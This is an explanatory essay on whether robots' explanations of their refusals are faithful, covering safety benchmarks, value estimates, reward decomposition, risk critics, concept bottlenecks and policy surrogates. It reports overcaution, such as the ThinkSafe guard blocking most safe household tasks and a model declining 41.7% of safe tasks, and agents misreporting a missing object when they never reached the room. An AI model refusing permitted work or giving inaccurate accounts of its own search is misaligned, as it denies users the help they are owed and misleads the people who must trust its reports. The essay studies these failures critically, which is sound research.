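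This removes any doubt about whether the agent declined, but the report can still hide a failure. The researchers examined cases in which their own system, ROAM, reported "NOT-FOUND" although the object was there, and 55.7% of these errors occurred because the agent had failed to reach the right room. For example, an agent standing in the hall might report that the plate isn't in the kitchen, when the faithful explanation would be that it never got to the kitchen.

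Their main score discourages such reports. For each attempt it is

$$S^{r}\,S^{d}\,C\;\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{p}{\ell}\right)$$

where $S^{r}$ is 1 if the agent reached the room, $S^{d}$ is 1 if its final decision was right, and *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view. *p* is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Suppose an agent reaches the room, correctly reports that the plate is missing and has seen 80% of the objects, but has searched only half as far as the reference. It scores 0.40. If it had searched twice as far as the reference, it would also score 0.40.

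ROAM averaged 6.1% on this score. The best of the other systems, DUET, averaged 4.2%, although it both reached the room and decided correctly in 33.8% of its attempts.

An agent scores higher when it has grounds for its report, but the score doesn't show that those grounds produced the decision, since an agent could search the whole room and then guess.

### Grading the stated reason

Some benchmarks give full credit for a refusal only if the reason is right. *RoboSafe* (2025) introduces a guard that monitors an agent in a simulated household and blocks dangerous actions. To exclude accidental blocks, the paper measures an "accurate refusal rate", the share of harmful instructions that the guard intercepts *and* for which it gives the correct reason. The guard averaged 89.89% across three agents, compared with 2.33% for the same agents without a guard. The paper doesn't describe its method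 for judging the reasons.

A high rate doesn't show that the reasons caused the blocks. An older guard, ThinkSafe, averaged only slightly less on the same measure, at 86.67%. But agents using ThinkSafe completed 24.11% of the *safe* tasks, compared with 96.22% without a guard and 89.00% with RoboSafe. ThinkSafe evidently blocks many actions when there is no danger. So when it blocks a dangerous action and correctly names the danger, it might well have blocked the action even if there had been no danger.

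*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories. A model receives a request with either one image or a sequence of up to eight. It can proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human, so the benchmark separates refusing a task from trying it and needing help. If the model picks the right response, GPT-5, as judge, compares the risk the model names with a reference answer, then checks whether the model's next step is suitable. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 existing models tested, getting everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences.

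Checking whether a model names the right risk catches errors that a refusal rate alone would miss. In the sequences, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refused about 66% of the requests it should have refused, but it named the wrong risk in 29% of those refusals. The models also write a short explanation, which the judge uses as context but doesn't score.

All this grading compares the model's reason with the right answer, so it measures whether the reason is correct rather than faithful. In one experiment, the researchers removed the image and left only the request. GPT-5.6 Sol still got everything right in 32.3% of the single-image tasks, compared with 50.3% with the image. Some of those tasks don't need the image, because some requests are harmful in any kitchen, and a model that decides to proceed doesn't have to name a risk. But if a model can name the right hazard without seeing it, a correct answer with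 the image present doesn't show that the model used the image.

Measuring faithfulness with these benchmarks would require changing the scene. If a guard blocks the microwave and cites a fork inside it, removing the fork should end the block. A tester should also leave the fork in and change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the worktop, to see whether the block remains. *EmbodiSafety* pairs most of its single images with several requests, whereas this test would pair one request with several versions of the image. Each scene should contain only one hazard, since a second could keep the block in place.

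The benchmarks would also have to grade the reasons models give for mistaken refusals. There is no correct reason to refuse a safe request, but an explanation can still be faithful if it states what actually led the model to refuse. *EmbodiSafety* grades the risk a model names only when the model has picked the right response. GPT-6 Astra did not simply proceed in 41.7% of the safe single-image tasks, so any risks it named in those cases were not graded.

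RoboSafe's guard would be the easiest of these systems to check. It writes its safety conditions as short pieces of Python code and blocks the action if any of them detects a risk. A grader could look up which condition caused the block and compare it with the stated reason. For systems that only output movement, the grader would first need paired runs like those of Hou and colleagues to establish that the robot had stopped pursuing the task.

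## What does a value estimate explain?

Robots that learn by trial and error often have no explicit check that a grader could look up, but many have a value estimate for each action. The estimate is the easiest thing to report when someone asks why the robot didn't act.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, for an agent that follows policy π afterwards, is the expected sum of its future rewards:

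$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid s,a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward *t* steps later, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the sponge and nothing otherwise. With no discounting (γ = 1), its value is the probability of delivery, so 0.12 means a 12% chance. With γ = 0.9, a robot *certain* to deliver the sponge 20 steps from now has a value of 0.9²⁰, also about 0.12.

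### Values that choose and values that train

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a common design in which a deep Q-network estimates the value of every available action and the agent takes the action with the highest value. As with any scoring rule, a faithful explanation gives the values of both the requested action and the chosen one.

An actor-critic system learns a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. During training, the critic's estimates show whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the training algorithm adjusts the actor to match. When the finished robot acts, its software usually runs only the actor. An engineer could change the critic's 0.12 to 0.95, or delete the critic, and the arm would move exactly as before. "I didn't pick it up because the value was only 0.12" is then unfaithful,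 even if 0.12 is an excellent estimate. The critic helps explain how the robot came to have this policy, which is a different question. (Some systems do let the critic choose among several actions that the actor proposes, and in those its numbers are part of the cause.)

Some agents that choose actions by value also choose partly at random. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots that picked each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/0.25}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value. If such a robot has two actions with values of 0.74 and 0.62, it picks the lower-valued one 38% of the time. In those cases, "I chose it because it had the highest value" is false, and a faithful explanation has to mention the random draw.

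### A value multiplied by a language score

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a kitchen robot, SayCan, that uses values to choose between whole skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". A language model scores each skill as a next step towards fulfilling the request. A value function estimates whether the robot would succeed at the skill from its present state. The robot multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

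$$\text{chosen skill}=\arg\max_{k}\; L_k(\text{request})\times V_k(\text{state})$$

Suppose the sponge robot uses this rule, and its programmer has given stopping a fixed score of 0.10. Picking up the sponge has a language score of 0.60 and a value of 0.12. Their product is 0.072, which is less than 0.10, so the robot stops. Any value above 0.10/0.60, or about 0.167, would have reversed the choice, so the low value is a faithful explanation of the refusal. But the language score is also part of the cause, because the robot would have tried to pick up the sponge despite the low value if that score had been above about 0.833. A complete explanation includes the value, the language score and the fixed score for stopping.

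In SayCan itself, stopping has a value of 0.1, which the robot multiplies by a language score, as it does for any other skill. If the language model gives picking up the sponge a probability of 0.60, at most 0.40 is left for stopping, so stopping scores at most 0.04. With the same value of 0.12, picking up the sponge scores 0.072, and the robot would go for it. Ahn and colleagues chose the 0.1 to make sure that planning ends when no skill is feasible.

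The value is also less like a probability than its 0-to-1 range suggests. The raw values for picking things up ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A rescaled value of 0.12, for example, was originally 0.236. Both numbers are used in the decision, but neither is a measured success rate. For putting an object down, the researchers assumed that the skill is always possible and set the value to 1.0, so a robot that cited this value would be reporting their assumption.

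There is good evidence that the values affect SayCan's choices. When Ahn and colleagues removed them and selected actions using only the language scores, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67% over 101 instructions. On the 11 instructions designed to test whether the robot took its own state and surroundings into account, it fell from 64% to 18%. We would still need the arithmetic above to identify which particular refusals the values caused.

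The values affect which skill the robot chooses, but not how it carries that skill out. For picking up objects, the values came from reinforcement learning, but a separate network that had learned by imitating people controlled the arm. The value may explain why the robot never starts towards the sponge, but it can't explain why the arm starts and then freezes halfway, because the network moving the arm doesn't use it.

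Even when the value did cause the refusal, we don't know why the value was low. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of the robot's errors to the values and the rest to the language model. An engineer who traces a wrong refusal to a value of 0.12 knows which component to repair, but not whether the problem was the lighting, the water or the training data.

### What the total hides

A value estimate adds up all the rewards that the agent expects. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. Swerving may have a high value because it brings the car closer to the goal or because it avoids an obstacle, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

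The same thing can happen with a refusal. Suppose a robot gets +10 for delivering the sponge, −50 for breaking a glass and a small penalty for each second it moves. Waiting is worth 0, and we'll ignore discounting.

In one kitchen, the sponge is at the bottom of a full sink, and the robot has a 10% chance of grasping it, after much groping. In another, the sponge is on a shelf among wine glasses, and the robot has an 80% chance of delivering it quickly but a 17% chance of breaking a glass. The robot estimates the value of picking up the sponge at −1.0 in both kitchens, so it waits. The owner should drain the sink in the first kitchen and move the glasses in the second, but she can't tell from this estimate which to do.

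The scale of the number is also arbitrary. If the programmer multiplies every reward by 100, the −1.0 becomes −100 and the robot behaves as before. The sign may mean little too. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes left because that action has a value of −0.181, which could well be the best available. SayCan largely avoids this problem because its training reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

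A value also depends on what the agent will do later. If the robot drops most wet objects on the way to the table, picking up the sponge would have a low value even if the sponge were easy to grasp, and moving it closer wouldn't help. The later behaviour may also differ from the finished robot's. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that some training methods learn the value of a policy that still takes random exploratory actions. For a robot beside a cliff, such a value includes the risk of a random step over the edge, which the finished robot would never take.

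### Restating the value as a chance of success

Cruz and colleagues propose that robots give the probability of completing the task instead of the value. They describe three ways to calculate it.

The simplest uses memory. For each action in each state, the robot counts how often it has taken the action ($T_t$) and how many of those times belonged to an attempt that reached the goal ($T_s$):

$$P(s,a)=\frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

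This takes a lot of memory, and the count includes the blunders the robot made before it had learned the task. A robot can instead learn the probability alongside its values, by adjusting an estimate after every step:

$$P(s,a)\leftarrow P(s,a)+\alpha\left[\varphi+P(s',a')-P(s,a)\right]$$

Here φ is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and α controls the size of the adjustment. There is no discounting, so a distant success counts as much as a near one.

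The cheapest method converts the value itself:

$$\hat P(s,a)=(1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1\right)$$

*R* is the reward for completing the task, σ is the randomness in the robot's movements, and the robot limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the only reward is *R* and it is *n* steps away, *Q* is about $R\gamma^n$, so the logarithm recovers the number of steps. The other constants shape the result into a curve that resembles the other two estimates.

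So the conversion measures distance. With *R* = 1 and σ = 0, it turns 0.12 into 54%, but the robot that is certain to deliver the sponge in 20 steps should report 100%, and the undiscounted robot with a 12% chance should report 12%. Cruz and colleagues did not design the formula for undiscounted values, however. In their navigation task, the goal was only a few rooms away, so long distances did not distort the result.

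In that task, the converted values were typically within about 10 percentage points of the counts. The learned probabilities were further off. When the researchers made 10% of the robot's movements unreliable, the learned probability of success for going right had a mean squared error of 0.0171, slightly larger than the 0.0166 for a control made by adding random noise to the counts. These comparisons show only whether the methods estimate the same probability, not whether that probability determines what the robot does.

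The counted and learned probabilities don't affect what the robot does. Cruz and colleagues state that the Q values determine the policy and that the learned probabilities are for explanation. If we changed one of these probabilities from 10% to 100%, the robot would do the same thing. In the example of the sponge among the wine glasses, the robot has an 80% chance of success if it picks up the sponge and none if it waits, yet it waits. Its chance of success can't be the reason, so a robot that could explain itself only in those terms couldn't faithfully explain why it waited.

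The converted value is different because it rises and falls with *Q*, except at the cut-offs. "It had the better score" therefore faithfully describes the choice of a robot that picks the action with the highest *Q*, but "it had a 54% chance" may still be false. The formula also doesn't work for the wine-glass kitchen, where the value is −1.0, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

People find explanations that give a probability of success much more useful than those that give a raw Q value. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed 228 people online one of the two kinds of explanation for each of eight robot actions and asked them to rate its usefulness from 0 to 10. The researchers excluded the participants who had taken under five minutes, about a fifth of the total, and analysed the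 other 183.

| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | People | Q value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2 out of 10) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (8–10 out of 10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The significance tests compared each kind of explanation with the midpoint of the scale, not with the other kind. The gap between the two kinds is too large among people with little knowledge for this to matter much, but it is small enough among the experts that a direct test would have been useful.

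The ratings measure plausibility, and the participants who rated the explanations for usefulness had no means of checking the numbers. In one explanation, a robot says that it moved left because doing so had a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. The alternative explanation gave a Q value of 0.744, which the conversion formula turns into 93.6%, not 95.8%. The 2020 paper had already paired 0.744 with 95.8% and attributed both to the conversion method.

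### Splitting the value into parts

Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the original value but split it by type of reward. The agent learns a separate value for each type, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

This separates the two kitchens that the total could not:

| Reward type | Wait | Pick up sponge from full sink | Pick up sponge among glasses |
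|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Broken glass | 0 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Movement | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** |

We can explain why the robot preferred waiting by subtracting the value of picking up from the value of waiting in each row. Among the glasses, waiting has an advantage of 8.5 for glass and 0.5 for movement, and a disadvantage of 8.0 for delivery. With many reward types, the list gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the glass is enough, since 8.5 exceeds 8.0, so the robot can leave out movement. A second short list gives the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary. In this case, it contains only the lost delivery. At the sink, the saved movement (2.0) outweighs the lost delivery (1.0).

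If the robot chooses by the total, each part contributes to the decision, and we can test its effect by changing it. When the sponge is among the glasses, changing the −8.5 term to −7.4 raises the total to +0.1, and the robot picks up the sponge. Removing the movement penalty raises the total only to −0.5, so the robot still waits. Raising the delivery value to 9.1 would also get the robot to move. The owner could therefore move the glasses or put the sponge where the robot is less likely to miss it.

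One part of a value estimate can cause an agent's choice and still predict future reward badly. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each part as if it alone will choose all the later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid world containing cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent reached the square below the treasure, then pushed against a wall until time ran out. The values of the separate parts showed the reason. Reaching the treasure ends the game, and the gold value was higher for any move that kept the game going, because it was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next. The agent never fetched it, because the other parts also influenced every later move.

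Juozapaitis and colleagues call such explanations misleading because the parts don't reflect what the agent will do. They are misleading if someone reads the gold value as a prediction. But the agent did compare these numbers, so "the gold value for pushing against the wall was too high" is a faithful explanation of its mistake. Their training method removes the bad predictions. It finds the next action with the highest *total*, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. In the grid world, the learned parts were almost exactly right.

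The same method gave a surprising result in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. The trained agent landed well, but the parts showed that its choice to fire the main engine near the ground depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards and little on the penalty for crashing. Shaping rewards are extra rewards that programmers add to speed up learning, in this case for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. "I fired the engine to avoid crashing" would be a plausible explanation and would give a correct reason for firing, but it would be unfaithful because that reason had little effect on the agent's choice.

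The split has to be built into the agent from the start, and someone has to choose the reward types. The explanation is no more specific than those types, so a value of −8.5 for broken glass doesn't identify which glass. The split alone may not help a layperson much. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Bar charts of the values for each reward type did not significantly improve people's understanding of the agent unless they also saw maps of which areas of the screen influenced it.

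*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits the critic of an actor-critic system into parts to help engineers find out why training goes wrong. The parts are well suited to this because the critic trains the actor. But if the finished robot runs only the actor, it doesn't use the critic to choose actions, whether or not the critic is split.

### Separate values for task and risk

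Refusals often concern danger, which makes it tempting to report a risk value of its own. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, train two critics for an agent that has already finished learning. One estimates future task reward, and the other estimates the future cost *c* of breaking safety constraints, such as hitting a wall:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots \mid s,a\right]$$

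The method needs no access to the inside of the policy, so it works on any agent, but this makes its explanations less faithful. The agent learned without the risk critic and now acts without it, so changing the critic's output from 0.4 to 0 would not change the agent's behaviour. The estimate may forecast trouble accurately, but "I turned away because the risk was 0.4" would be a false explanation. The agents in the experiments used soft actor-critic, so their own task critics would not normally choose their actions either.

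xSRL also condenses the agent's behaviour into a graph. Each node groups similar states and shows their average task and risk values, and the arrows show the agent's actions. Shefin and colleagues measured how well the graph matched five versions of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The "attacked" agent sometimes had to take harmful actions, and the last three had safety measures against this.

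| Agent | Actions the graph predicted correctly | Error in risk value | Error in task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Attacked | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Trained for task and safety together (SQRL) | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, the error in risk is less than 33.5% even under attack, but only the agent protected by AdvExRL has an error that low. For the protected agents, the graph predicted only about a third of the actions. Even zeros in the error columns would show only that the averages on the graph matched the estimates for individual states, not that risk influenced the agent.

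Adding the values to the graph also made little difference to readers. Shefin and colleagues tested 270 people on what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For unprotected agents, people got 60.4% of the answers right both with the graph alone and with the values added. For protected agents, the values raised the average from 73.7% to 77.4%.

One of the paper's additions does put risk on the decision path. For two of the protected agents, a shield compares the risk value of each proposed action with a fixed limit:

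$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)>\text{limit}$$

If an action's estimated risk is above the limit, the shield discards the action and takes one from a separate safety policy. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the critic estimates the risk of reaching for the sponge at 0.4. If we lower the estimate to 0.2, the shield lets the robot reach, so "The risk was 0.4 and my limit is 0.3" faithfully explains why the robot gave up reaching. It doesn't explain what the robot did instead, because the safety policy chose that action. Without the shield, the same estimate from the same critic explained nothing about the robot's behavior.

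The graph labels each arrow a "task decision" or a "safety decision" based on which kind was more common among the states in a node. If the shield stepped in for 40% of those states, the arrow is still labeled "task decision", which is wrong for those refusals. The labels were right 94.7% of the time with RRL-MF, largely because the task policy took most of the actions, and 59.2% of the time with AdvExRL. Logging each comparison the shield makes would avoid this problem, but the log wouldn't show what in the camera image raised the risk to 0.4.

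## Can perceived features explain a refusal?

A risk estimate of 0.4 may explain why a robot stopped reaching for the sponge, but its owner probably wants to know what it saw, such as a hand in the sink or a kettle in the way. These are perceived features, which are things the robot represents about the scene.

Some robots use a decision procedure that takes named features as input, so an explanation can cite the facts the procedure used. Others run a network that turns pixels into movements, and researchers have to form a hypothesis afterwards about which features mattered.

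### Tracing a belief to its source

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that arranges objects on a table and plans with logical rules. One rule forbids it from putting anything on an object with an irregular surface. When someone asks why it did not put a blue cube on a tennis ball, it answers, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

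The robot finds such answers by belief tracing, which works backwards from a belief in four steps:

1. Find the rules that have this belief as their conclusion.
2. Check whether the robot currently holds the beliefs that each rule requires.
3. For each rule that passes, add a branch to a proof tree and store the rule and its supporting beliefs there.
4. Treat each supporting belief in the same way, until no further rule supports any of them.

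Suppose the robot believes that a stack is unstable. Under one rule, an object is unstable if it has a small base. Under another, an object has a small base if it is big and on top of a small object. No rule supports the beliefs about size and position, so the tree ends with them, and the robot gives them as its reason.

The planner uses the same rules and beliefs that the explanation cites, so the explanation is faithful to the reasoning. In the tennis ball example, though, the rule doesn't fully explain why the robot put the cube on the table, because it might have done so even if the ball had been a flat block. But if someone had asked the robot to put the cube on the ball, the rule would be the reason for refusing.

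The statements at the ends of the tree also need careful interpretation. The robot's vision software works with probabilities, and the robot converts likely observations into plain logical statements, so "I observed an irregular surface" may rest on a score that only just passed the threshold. Mota and Sridharan acknowledge that a low threshold can lead to wrong inferences. If a branch ends in one of the robot's default assumptions, the robot must say "I assumed" rather than "I observed" for the explanation to be faithful. When the rules can't determine whether a stack is stable, a neural network classifies the image, and the trace can't go further back than that network's output.

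### Turning votes into phrases

Other robots weigh many features at once. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the decisions of a robot that navigates indoors without a map. The robot's software contains procedures called Advisors, each based on one consideration, and some of them can veto actions. If the Advisor for avoiding walls vetoes every forward move, the robot reports, "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward." This explanation is faithful because the veto left the robot no alternative.

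When several actions survive the vetoes, the remaining Advisors score each one from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. WHY then calculates how far Advisor *i*'s score for action *k* stands out from its other scores:

$$t_{ik}=\frac{c_{ik}-\bar c_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the score, and $\bar c_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that Advisor's scores. In the paper's example, a forward move of 1.6 metres wins by one point:

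| Advisor and its concern | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Forward 1.6 m | *t* for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom: keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey: use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| **Total** | **5** | **19** | **21** | **22** | |

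Greedy's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so its *t* is (10 − 3)/4.69, or 1.49. WHY turns values between 0.75 and 1.5 into "want" and higher ones into "really want", and uses matching phrases for opposition. It leaves out Advisors with values close to zero. The robot therefore says that although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has been, it moved forward "because I want to get close to our target".

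The sentence is based on the scores that decided the vote, but it describes them poorly. The winner got 9 more points than the runner-up, action 3, from Greedy and 1 more from ElbowRoom, but 8 fewer from Convey and 1 fewer from Explorer. The sentence mentions Explorer's opposition but omits Convey's, which was eight times as large. It also omits ElbowRoom, although without that Advisor the two actions would have tied at 12 points and the robot would have picked one at random. The *t*-statistic compares an Advisor's score with its own average, whereas the robot compared totals. Subtracting the runner-up's scores from the winner's, as Juozapaitis and colleagues do with values, would describe the vote better.

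WHY's answer to "How sure are you?" has a similar problem. It measures agreement as $2p(1-p)$, where *p* is the Advisors' average score for the chosen action divided by 10, and treats a result above 0.45 as a conflict between reasons. If every Advisor gave the action 5 out of 10, they would agree perfectly, but the result would be 0.5 and the robot would report a conflict.

### Actions computed from named concepts

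In a concept bottleneck policy, a network predicts named concepts from the image, such as "sponge visible" or "hand in sink", and a second stage chooses the action from those concepts alone. To check whether "sponge visible: no" caused a refusal, a tester can change it to "yes" and see whether the robot starts the task.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) splits the policy further, into a chain:

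$$s_t\rightarrow\Omega_t\rightarrow\Gamma_t\rightarrow a_t$$

The agent detects objects (Ω) in its observation, works out relations between them (Γ) and uses those relations to choose an action. In the kitchen, Ω might contain the positions of the gripper and the sponge, and Γ the distance between them. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), points out that the last step must be readable too, for example by using a decision tree, because otherwise we know which concepts the agent used but not how they produced the action.

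The second stage often receives a score for each concept rather than a yes-or-no answer, and the score can also contain information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a model that has to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", on images that contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always false, so correct yes-or-no answers would not help the model. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it still does much better than chance because the scores preserve some of the image's structure.

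*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information that the scores $\hat c$ give about the output *y* once we know the yes-or-no concepts *c*:

$$I_{\text{leakage}}=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

*H* is entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. Suppose "sponge visible" is "no" in 100 states. In 50 of them the score is 0.31 and the robot refuses, and in the other 50 the score is 0.12 and the robot searches the counter. The yes-or-no answer leaves one bit of uncertainty about what the robot will do, and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. Perhaps the network learned to output 0.31 whenever there is a hand in the sink. "No sponge is visible" would then be true in all 100 states, but the hand would have caused the 50 refusals.

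Leakage can occur even when the concepts are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that it is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt performance. One check is to give the second stage only concepts that are irrelevant to the task and see how well it performs.

Rounding the scores to yes or no before the second stage helps limit the information that gets through, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this method as ad hoc. It isn't a complete fix. *Promises and Pitfalls* reports that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves plenty of room to encode other information. Some designs also add a route around the concepts, which *In Defense of Information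 Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as a direct path for other information to reach the output.

*Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays Go and assigns each position to one of a set of concepts. One concept was active in 15.4% of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random ones, its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. This shows that the positions matter, but not that the concept explains the agent's moves, because random moves there would lower the win rate whatever the concept meant. The researchers also ran a more direct test, in which they overrode the assigned concept and checked whether the move changed.

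### Heat maps, altered images and shared credit

Most VLAs have no list of concepts to consult. One option is a saliency map, a heat map over the camera image that marks the pixels that most influence the action. Software can estimate this influence from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would change an action's score. It can also cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the score changes.

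If the map for a refusal is brightest over the sink, it shows which pixels supposedly influenced the network, but not why they mattered. The sink may have mattered because of the water, because of the hand, or because most of the training images in which the robot stopped happened to show a sink. Experiments are needed to establish whether those pixels influenced the action at all.

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the observation in which the agent would have acted differently. For the sponge robot, it might be the same camera image with a sponge added to the counter. Saulières notes that researchers have used this type of explanation relatively little in reinforcement learning. We can easily run the policy on the altered image to check whether the robot moves. It is less certain why the robot moves, because an image generator that adds a sponge may also brighten the counter.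 Moving the kettle might also end the refusal, so a single altered image may not show every way to change the decision.

Features can also exist inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies internal concepts such as "slow" in trained VLAs and changes the robots' behaviour by intervening on them. The names were assigned afterwards, but the intervention is evidence that the features affect movement. An explanation of a particular refusal would need the same kind of evidence for the feature it cites.

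Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a decision among all the features. For feature *i* out of *n*, the value is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Bigl(v(B_R\cup\{i\})-v(B_R)\Bigr)$$

*R* is one of the *n*! orders in which we might learn the features. $B_R$ is the set of features that come before *i* in that order, and *v* is the policy's expected output when we know only the features in a given set. The value is the average change in the expected output, over all orders, when we learn feature *i*.

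The robot moves only if its reading of the request and its sponge detector both pass. If it moves in 90% of the states it encounters, its expected output is 0.9 before either result is known. When both checks fail, learning of either failure lowers this to 0, and then learning of the other changes nothing. Each feature therefore gets half of the difference, or −0.45. This is a good result because changing one score at a time would have revealed neither cause.

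Now suppose that the robot has only the detector check, and that the detector fails exactly when the kitchen is dark. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a version of *v* that accounts for such correlations. Under that version, knowing that the kitchen is dark also lowers the expected output to 0, so brightness and the detector score again get −0.45 each. But if we brightened the kitchen without changing the detector score, the robot would still refuse. The values are the same whether the robot checks both features or only the detector score.

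### Readable imitations of a policy

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a policy. Saulières lists 34 works that build one, half of them with decision trees, which reach an action through a series of threshold questions. Li and colleagues use Shapley values to build theirs, with a method called SILVER:

1. Calculate the Shapley values of the features in each recorded state.
2. Group the states by these values, with one group for each action.
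3. Find states about midway between two groups, where the policy should be close to switching actions.
4. Fit a linear equation to those states, as the border between the two actions.

They tested it on CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. For one policy, the border is

$$0.193x+0.523\dot x+\theta+\dot\theta=0.0014$$

where *x* is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark speeds. The angle and its rate of change have equal weight.

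Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fit surrogates to every recorded state instead of only those near the borders. For a CartPole policy trained with the same algorithm, their linear equation gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as its rate of change. The two surrogates balanced the pole about equally well. Their comparison uses the SILVER equations that Li and colleagues published, so the two surrogates may imitate differently trained policies. Even so, a surrogate's success at balancing the pole clearly doesn't show which weights the policy uses.

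The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the policy:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\right]$$

*S* is the set of test states, $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, π is the policy, and the bracket equals 1 when the two give the same action and 0 otherwise. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER to games with more actions by labeling each border state with the action the policy selects there. The table shows results from that paper and from ReShap.

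| Surrogate | Game | Same action as policy | Reward compared with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Qian and Zhao) | Ms. Pac-Man | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Decision tree (Qian and Zhao) | Road Runner | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Decision tree (Qian and colleagues) | Lunar Lander | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (Qian and colleagues) | Lunar Lander | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure of the surrogate and its agreement with the policy as secondary. That suits an engineer who wants to replace the policy with the surrogate. For explaining the policy, agreement should come first, because a surrogate that earns almost twice the policy's reward must be behaving differently.

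The surrogates for the two arcade games also explain little, because a network compresses each screen into 16 unnamed numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one tree chooses a move because feature 13 is above 0.81 and features 7 and 11 are below their thresholds. In Lunar Lander, the features are physical quantities, so the tree tests quantities like the speed of descent.

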